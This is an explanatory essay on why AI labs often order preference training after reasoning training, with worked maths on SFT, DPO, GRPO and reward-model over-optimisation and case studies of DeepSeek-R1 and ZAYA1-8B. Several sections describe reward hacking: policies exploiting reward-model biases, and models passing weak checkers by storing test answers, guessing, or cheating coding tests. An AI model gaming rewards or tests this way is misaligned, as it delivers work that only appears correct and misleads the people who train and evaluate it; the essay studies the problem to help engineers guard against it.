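# Why AI labs often put preference training after reasoning training

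## The two kinds of training and the order in which labs run them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers build it in two phases, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about two other politicians, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model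 into an assistant.

Three methods make up most of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. Reasoning RL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned higher rewards. The problems, mostly mathematics and code, have answers that a program can check, so the method is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nearly every lab starts with SFT. Labs run the other two in either order or together, and the choice matters because every stage changes the same weights. A later stage can weaken abilities that an earlier one built, which researchers call forgetting, and an earlier stage determines which responses the model is likely to try when a later one begins.

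### One prompt through three kinds of training

The prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", from Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, can illustrate all three methods. The answer is 77.

For SFT, the developer needs a good response to copy. A person writes it, or a stronger model does: it lists the eight primes, adds them up and ends with 77. If the developer wants a reasoning model, the example also contains a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a problem and before its final answer. Training then raises the probability of each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

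$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ (RL researchers call it the policy). The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the data is different. It teaches the question-and-answer format well, but the model only sees responses to copy, not its own mistakes, and nothing in the loss directly makes a bad response less likely. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, counts this as the large difference between SFT and reinforcement learning.

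Preference training starts from a comparison. The SFT model answers the prime question twice, and a labeller picks the answer she likes better. Both answers give 77, but one is a single line and the other lists every prime and running total. The label records only which answer she preferred. A hurried labeller might have picked the longer answer even if it had ended in 78.

A reward model turns many such choices into a score. Developers usually start from a copy of the SFT model and give it a final layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for this use. For two responses $A$ and $B$ to one prompt it reads

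$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $r_A$ is short for $r(x,A)$, the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the written-out answer scores 2 and the one-liner 1. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is then $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, and no value of it means "correct". Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. A gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31; the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.31.

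OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. They used some 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. A further 31,000 prompts, without any human labels, served for the reinforcement learning itself: the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and an RL algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF. Its objective has a second term:

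$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so its scores mean little when the policy moves far from them. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

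### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without any sampling during training. The argument takes three steps. First, the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Second, turn that equation round and solve for the reward:

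$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. Third, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the model's own probabilities. With $\Delta(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it is

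$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

For each pair, the formula takes how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and gives a high loss when the difference is small or negative. Before the first update the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer about primes and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to about 0.63, so the pair continues to influence training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger the more wrongly the model currently ranks them. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this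 weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO in this form uses fewer resources, but it learns from a fixed set of responses, some of which the current model would no longer produce, whereas RLHF scores responses that the current model generates.

### Reasoning RL and the group average

For reasoning RL the prime question goes back to the model, which this time answers it several times over. Each complete response is a rollout. A short program extracts the final number from each and compares it with 77: reward 1 for a match, 0 otherwise. Many labs then use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning model, defines the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as

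$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's own reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group.

For example, one of four rollouts might give the answer 77. Another leaves out 19 and gives 58, a third includes 1 as a prime and gives 78, and the fourth includes 9 as a prime and gives 86.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.25) | Divided by standard deviation (0.433) |
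|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 58 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 78 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 86 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first rollout more probable and the other three less probable. If two of the four had been right, the right ones would have had an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Many teams therefore screen their problems beforehand. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* that they typically keep those the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time.

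The full GRPO objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the rollout's new probability to its old one, clips that ratio to limit how far a single batch can move the model, and subtracts a KL penalty. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and gave the penalty a small coefficient of 0.001. The whole rollout, including the reasoning trace, shares one advantage. The program checks only the boxed number at the end, so a muddled derivation that reaches 77 earns the same reward as a clean one.

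Preference training by RL differs from reasoning RL in where the reward comes from, and the same algorithms can work for both. GRPO, for example, runs just as well on a reward model's scores as on a program's, and several labs use it with reward models.

### Checkers and reward models

A checker can establish whether an answer is right, whereas a reward model predicts what people would prefer. In a cross-validation test for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. This is close to the 72.6% rate at which training labellers agreed with one another, but it still leaves more than a quarter of comparisons wrong. Because reinforcement learning searches for high scores, it can lead a policy to responses that score well without being good, which researchers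 call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* cites this danger as a reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks.

With a learned reward, the KL penalty keeps the model in the region where the scores can be trusted. This protection is less necessary with a checker, and Lambert lists three reasoning projects from 2025 that set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to zero: Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. The penalty has begun to return for long tasks with many tool calls, to keep training stable.

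Checkers have limits too: they cover little of what people ask for, and a wrong answer can pass. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 57% of their prompts were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. No program can mark an explanation of opportunity cost, for example. Even when a program can check the answer, the check may be too weak. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker tests it on three inputs, 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stored those three answers would get the full reward.

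Labs also mix the two kinds of reward in practice. Lambert calls the clean distinction pedagogical, since much current RL combines checkers with reward models and rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria that another model uses to grade the response.

### From InstructGPT to specialist teachers

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the order of stages became an open question. InstructGPT (March 2022) used a single pipeline of SFT, reward model and RL, with no checkable rewards. Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) repeated the RL stage over several rounds and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3 (July 2024) dropped online RL, used its reward model only to filter samples, and ran six rounds of SFT and DPO. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 (November 2024) kept SFT and DPO and added a third stage, a small RL run on about 10,000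 checkable prompts. On this account, preference training came first because the new stage was added to the end of an existing recipe. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) then made large-scale reasoning RL the centre of post-training and arranged the other stages around it. During 2026, many labs replaced the single long sequence with specialists trained in parallel on different domains. They combine these specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own rollouts and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to conflict, since combining maths, code and agentic RL in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and partly to convenience, since separate teams can work on separate specialists.

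### Eighteen published recipes

The evidence on how often preference training comes last includes developers' own reports, which give the training stages for several models. These reports are *DeepSeek-R1*; Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025); *GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese model built for coding and agentic work; *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), on a small reasoning model from the San Francisco company Zyphra; and *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models and the K2 Horizon models they build on. For most of the other models, the order comes from Lambert's and Timbers's summaries. Lambert helped build Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he is close to a first-hand source on those two.

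| Group | Model | Date | Stages after pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | SFT → reasoning RL → SFT → mixed RL, preference rewards at the end | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Reasoning first | Qwen3 (flagship models) | May 2025 | SFT → reasoning RL → SFT → general RL | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Reasoning first | Qwen3-VL | Nov 2025 | SFT → distillation → reasoning RL → general RL | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
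| Reasoning first | Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | SFT → reasoning RL → RLHF | Lambert, *Lecture 5* |
| Reasoning first | GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | SFT → reasoning RL → agentic RL → general RL, with cross-stage distillation | *GLM-5* |
| Reasoning first | ZAYA1-8B | May 2026 | SFT → three stages of reasoning RL → behavioural RL | Washbourne and colleagues |
| Preference first | Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | SFT → DPO → reasoning RL | Lambert and Timbers |
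| Preference first | Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | SFT → DPO → reasoning RL | Lambert and Timbers |
| Preference first | Nemotron-Cascade | Dec 2025 | SFT → RLHF → reasoning RL, domain by domain | NVIDIA; Lambert, *Q&A 3* |
| Preference first | Jais 3 | 2026 | SFT → final token preference optimisation → reasoning RL | *Jais 3* |
| Mixed or parallel | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | RL specialists → SFT on their outputs → one mixed RL stage | Lambert and Timbers |
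| Mixed or parallel | MiMo-V2-Flash | Dec 2025 | SFT → specialist teachers → on-policy distillation | Lambert and Timbers |
| Mixed or parallel | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | SFT → joint RL on text and images | Lambert and Timbers |
| Mixed or parallel | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Mar 2026 | SFT → RL by domain, with on-policy distillation in between | Lambert, *Q&A 3* |
| Mixed or parallel | DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | More than ten specialists → on-policy distillation | Lambert and Timbers |
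| Mixed or parallel | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT → two rounds of on-policy distillation, more than ten teachers | Lambert and Timbers |
| Mixed or parallel | MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three RL specialists → SFT on their traces → final RL | Lambert and Timbers |
| Mixed or parallel | K2 Horizon | 2026 | RL specialists → merger → SFT, plus a short preference stage on small models | *Jais 3* |

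Six of the eighteen recipes put preference training after reasoning training, four put it before, and eight have no clear sequence of the two. One of the four is doubtful. K2 Horizon used final token preference optimisation, which is preference training by name, but it did so to stop its small models repeating themselves rather than to teach them what people like. Labs therefore often put preference training after reasoning training, but six of eighteen is too few to say they usually do.

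Mixed or parallel training is more common in the recipes from 2026. Of the nine recipes from before 2026, four run reasoning first and two are mixed or parallel; of the nine from 2026, two run reasoning first and six are mixed or parallel. The rows are not independent, though. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the same institute, and Qwen3-VL inherits from Qwen3. DeepSeek has moved from the first group to the third, and NVIDIA has a model in every group, all published between December 2025 and June 2026. A company with NVIDIA's resources would probably not publish all three kinds of recipe if there were a settled engineering reason for one order.

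All eighteen recipes come from labs that describe their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the labs most readers will think of first, do not publish the full order of their training stages. Lambert says only that models such as ChatGPT and Claude involve many iterative rounds of training. Assuming that closed models follow the same order as open ones is therefore a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one where engineers face the same problems.

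Even when a lab publishes its stages, which kind of training came first or last is a matter of degree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to RL post-training, points out that DeepSeek-R1's recipe alternates SFT and RL twice, with each stage supplying material for the next. Preferences can also enter well before any stage named for them. Llama 3's reward model chose which samples went into SFT. DeepSeek began R1's training with SFT examples whose reasoning it describes as conversational and human-aligned, so a judgement about what readers like came before any reasoning RL. Qwen3's developers used automatically generated checklists to assess the quality of some SFT responses, and GLM-5's developers adjusted the style of its chat answers during SFT.

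The final stages also mix different kinds of training. Qwen3's general RL covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, and GLM-5 follows its general RL with a round of distillation meant to recover lost abilities. Parallel recipes only move the question of order to the specialist teachers, each of which has its own training history. Lambert and Timbers describe the teachers behind MiMo-V2-Flash as products of older-style post-training recipes, which have their own order that isn't visible after the final distillation.

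## DeepSeek-R1: the reward model comes last and runs briefly

Before building R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without SFT or preference training. It ran reasoning RL directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. The R1 recipe described in *DeepSeek-R1* keeps the reasoning RL and adds three other stages to address these faults.

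### The four stages

The recipe starts with a small round of SFT, which DeepSeek calls the cold start. The team sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and reached the right answer. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The motive was mainly commercial, because DeepSeek thinks users find a trace more engaging when it reads like first-person thinking. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples to produce a checkpoint called Dev1.

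DeepSeek then ran reasoning RL using GRPO, with rule-based rewards for a correct answer and the right format. It added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward stopped the mixing of languages but slightly lowered a coding score. The checkpoint after this stage is Dev2.

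DeepSeek then used Dev2, the model from the reasoning stage, to write training data. Through rejection sampling, it generated several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and were partly reused from the SFT data of DeepSeek's chat model V3. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on all 800,000 examples instead of continuing to train Dev2, so what Dev2 had learned reached the next checkpoint, Dev3, only through the text Dev2 had written.

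The last stage was RL again, with checkers and reward models together. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The formula describes a mixed batch of prompts. The checker provides the reward for an answer to a maths problem, and a reward model provides it for a poem.

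DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. A language model, V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team also matched the lengths of winning and losing responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. During RL, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user sees, which limited its interference with the reasoning trace. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored both the trace and the summary.

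### Four hundred steps

The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. If it kept the earlier RL stage's batch size of 32 questions per step, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, fewer than a fifth of the general prompts it had collected. DeepSeek says it stopped there because more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". In the paper's discussion of limitations, it says more generally that it ran RL for only hundreds of steps where no reliable reward exists.

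The evidence is a single graph in supplementary section B.5 of *DeepSeek-R1*, from a run with the helpfulness reward model. During training, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek interprets this as the policy exploiting biases in the reward model. The graph fits that explanation, but it also fits ordinary forgetting. The helpfulness model never learned to judge programming, so the policy could have earned a higher reward by actually improving at chat while losing coding skill. To distinguish the two explanations, DeepSeek would have needed human ratings of the chat responses over the same run. If people liked the later responses less while the reward rose, that would be reward hacking in the strict sense. Under either explanation, the graph gives a reason to stop training early.

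DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, from 1 to 0.7 for the final stage. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 88% and 12% at 0.7. DeepSeek says it made the change because higher temperatures led to incoherent text at this stage. At the lower temperature, the policy also produces fewer unusual responses, which probably gives it fewer chances to find a flaw in the reward model, though DeepSeek does not make that argument.

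### Which stage moved which scores

DeepSeek tested every checkpoint on the same benchmarks. In the table, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces measure programming, Aider-Polyglot measures code editing, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard measure chat quality by having a GPT-4 model choose between responses.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold-start SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (800,000-sample SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
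|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

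Reasoning RL raised AIME by 15 points and LiveCodeBench by 6. Chat scores stayed roughly the same, with AlpacaEval gaining 5.7 points and ArenaHard losing 3.8. The final RL stage mainly improved chat, adding 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard but less than 2 on AIME. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say the final stage improved code and mathematics only marginally because most of the reasoning training had already happened.

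The Codeforces rating does not fit that description. It rose by 283 points in the final stage, compared with 153 during reasoning RL, probably because the first 1,300 steps of the final stage were also reasoning RL. DeepSeek did not publish scores for a checkpoint at step 1,300, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any gain came from the 400 steps with preference rewards. The gains in chat scores likely came from those 400 steps, since earlier reasoning RL had barely changed those scores.

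The ArenaHard gain also needs some caution. V3 judged the pairs for the helpfulness model using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so R1 was trained towards the preferences of a judge much like the one that later graded it. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, provides better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

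### Why a reward model supports fewer steps than a checker

A check for the right answer works as well at step 10,000 as at step 1, whereas a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. Suppose the longer response was usually the preferred one in its training pairs. The reward model will then give longer responses higher scores. This works until the policy writes responses longer than any in those pairs, at which point extra length no longer improves them. After that, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse.

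Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the human labellers. They called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, trained a policy against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

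$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the policy. The constant $a$ sets the size of the early gains and $b$ sets how fast they wear off. Both depend on the reward model. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

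$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. Putting $d^*$ back into the formula gives a peak gain of $b\,d^*$.

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at $\log d^* = 1.5$, so $d^*$ is about 4.48, the KL divergence is about 20, and the gain is about 1.79. At half that distance the gain is 1.52, or 85% of the maximum. At twice the distance it is 1.10, or 61%. At $d \approx 12.2$ it is zero, and any further training leaves the policy worse than when it started.

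These percentages hold for any $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A lab that stops at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the possible gain, while one that runs for twice the ideal number loses 39%. Few labs know where their peak lies, so stopping too early is safer than running too long.

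A better reward model moves the peak further out. In these experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model along the way also helps. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the estimated extra gain from $k$ rounds is $b\,d\log k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. DeepSeek gives the extra resources this retraining needs as another reason to avoid reward models for reasoning tasks.

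In the 2022 experiments, a stronger KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not change the gold reward at any given distance, so it worked like early stopping. DeepSeek's penalty was weak, and during the reasoning stage the engineers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point. If they kept these settings for the final stage, the number of steps was the main limit on how far the preference reward could push the model.

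### Newer results on over-optimisation

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial judge, so the formula is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the right number of steps in a modern recipe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. A DPO stage can therefore also run too long, even though it has no separate reward model.

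Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Their theoretical bound on the gain in true reward is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, moving the policy further cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation.

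Adding preference data helps only slowly. If the best achievable gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, ten times as many pairs as DeepSeek's 66,000 would raise it by only about 10% and would justify about 21% more KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so whether the result holds for a recipe like R1's is untested.

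Not every flawed reward produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so selecting by those scores does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the responses that training makes more common. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps is therefore specific to its reward model and policy, and another lab could need a shorter run or be able to use a longer one.

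### Why the preference phase comes at the end

Over-optimisation explains why DeepSeek kept the preference phase short. It does not by itself explain why the phase comes last, because 400 steps at the beginning would optimise against the reward model no more than 400 steps at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* does not compare the two placements, so any reason for the order has to be inferred from how the training stages fit together.

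One reason preference training came late is specific to R1. Both SFT stages started from V3-Base, so preference RL before the 800,000-sample SFT would have influenced the final model only through the sampled text. It had to come after that restart to change the final weights directly. This explains why it was in the final RL stage, but not why it came at the end of that stage, since DeepSeek could have run the 400 preference steps before the 1,300 reasoning steps.

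The limit on how long the reward model can run affects the order of training here. If the preference steps had come first, the model would have gone on to train for 1,300 steps with no reward for good chat. DeepSeek could have protected chat quality by leaving the reward model on, but the policy would then have trained against it for all 1,700 steps, which the team wanted to avoid. Protecting reasoning during a late preference phase is much easier, because checkers can run for as long as the lab likes. The final stage's reward formula includes them for this kind of mixed training.

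This argument only works if reasoning RL weakens what preference training has taught. R1's scores give that assumption weak support. ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2 during the earlier reasoning stage, but AlpacaEval rose and IF-Eval hardly changed. That stage also started from a model given SFT on a few thousand examples, and a model that had already been through preference RL might have lost more. Early preference training might also narrow the range of solutions a model tries during reasoning RL. DeepSeek had a similar worry about human examples when it skipped SFT for R1-Zero, yet it began R1 with conversational SFT.

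One objection to contrasting checkers with reward models is that policies exploit checkers too. *DeepSeek-R1* describes its rule-based rewards as reliable, but DeepSeek had to work to make them so. It left mathematical proofs out of the RL data because their correctness is hard to determine. For a set of contest problems without public tests, it had a language model write test cases, removed those that correct programs failed, and kept those that caught known wrong programs. A new kind of wrong program could still pass. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess earned the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. In coding environments, models can also cheat the tests.

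The difference is therefore one of degree and depends on how good the checker is. If engineers notice that a wrong program passes, they can add a test that catches it, whereas correcting a reward model's bias usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining it. But an unnoticed exploit gets more reward the longer training runs, and reasoning RL is the stage labs run longest. If a lab's tests are weak, a long reasoning stage can cause the same kind of damage DeepSeek feared from its reward model.

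## ZAYA1-8B: single-turn preference data after multi-step reasoning

Unlike DeepSeek, Zyphra explains why it put preference training last. Its ZAYA1-8B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 700 million of its 8 billion parameters for each token. Washbourne and colleagues ran reasoning RL first and left chat, style and instruction following to a final stage. They say this order "prioritizes capability extraction from verifiable signals". This reason shows which goal mattered more to the team, but Zyphra did not try the opposite order and does not say what would go wrong with it. Two practical explanations fit the recipe, although Zyphra offers neither: preference data is in the wrong format for teaching long reasoning, and it goes out of date as the model changes.

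### The stages and their settings

After SFT, RL begins with a 232-step warm-up on competition mathematics and puzzles. Zyphra kept only problems that the model had solved at most 75% of the time. The next 400 steps use RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 programs that generate puzzles at adjustable difficulty. A program raises the difficulty when more than 70% of a group of attempts succeed, and lowers it when none do. The model then trains for 384 steps on mathematics and code, and for another 464 with more code. In some of the code tasks, the model has to find an input that breaks a faulty program. In others, it sees the last parts of several earlier attempts at a problem and has to write one better solution, because Zyphra wanted to use the model that way after release.

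These stages add up to 1,480 steps, almost all on checkable tasks. Behavioural RL follows with 384 steps, about a fifth of the combined total. It makes one pass through 80,000 chat prompts, one through simple instruction-following prompts, and one through harder ones. The step counts are only a rough guide to the amount of data. The chat prompts alone would fill 625 minibatches of 128 prompts, so a step presumably covers more than one minibatch.

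| Setting | Reasoning stages | Behavioural RL |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,480 | 384 |
| Response length | Median about 17,600 tokens in the warm-up, around 50,000 in RLVE-Gym | Not reported |
| Reward | Checker, nearly always 0 or 1 | Normalised reward-model score, with a checker for explicit instructions |
| Advantage | (reward − mean) / mean | (reward − mean) / standard deviation |
| Reward for shorter answers | Yes | No |
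| Learning rate | Up to $1\times10^{-5}$ | Lowest of all stages, in a range that starts at $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| KL penalty | None | None |

The two advantage formulas differ most on hard problems, where dividing by the mean reward, as Zyphra does, gives rare successes much more weight than dividing by the standard deviation. If one of 16 rollouts is right, the mean reward is 0.0625, and the correct rollout gets an advantage of +15 under Zyphra's formula and +3.9 under the other. If eight are right, both formulas give each correct rollout +1.

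Dividing by the mean would make little sense with a reward model, because its scores have no natural zero. Two responses with scores of 2 and 1 would get advantages of +0.33 and −0.33. With scores of 102 and 101, which represent the same preference, they would get about +0.005 and −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1 in both cases. Washbourne and colleagues do not explain why they changed formulas for the last stage, but this is probably the reason.

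The length reward also depends on having a right answer, because it compares the correct responses to one problem, raising the reward for short ones and lowering it for long ones. When half of the model's attempts are correct, the adjustment at full strength ranges from +0.25 to −0.25. A chat prompt has no set of correct responses to compare.

For instruction-following prompts, a checker first tests whether the response obeys the explicit instruction. Responses that fail get a reward of zero, and the reward model scores the rest. Without this check, a fluent answer that ignored the instruction could still earn a good score. The zero works as a penalty only if most responses that obey score above zero, which depends on a normalisation that Zyphra does not describe.

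An experiment without such a rule suggests why Zyphra wanted one. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used RL to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, with a reward model as the only source of reward. Llama's score on IFEval, which tests simple constraints such as avoiding commas, fell from 72.3 to 57.1 during training. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response has followed a specific instruction.

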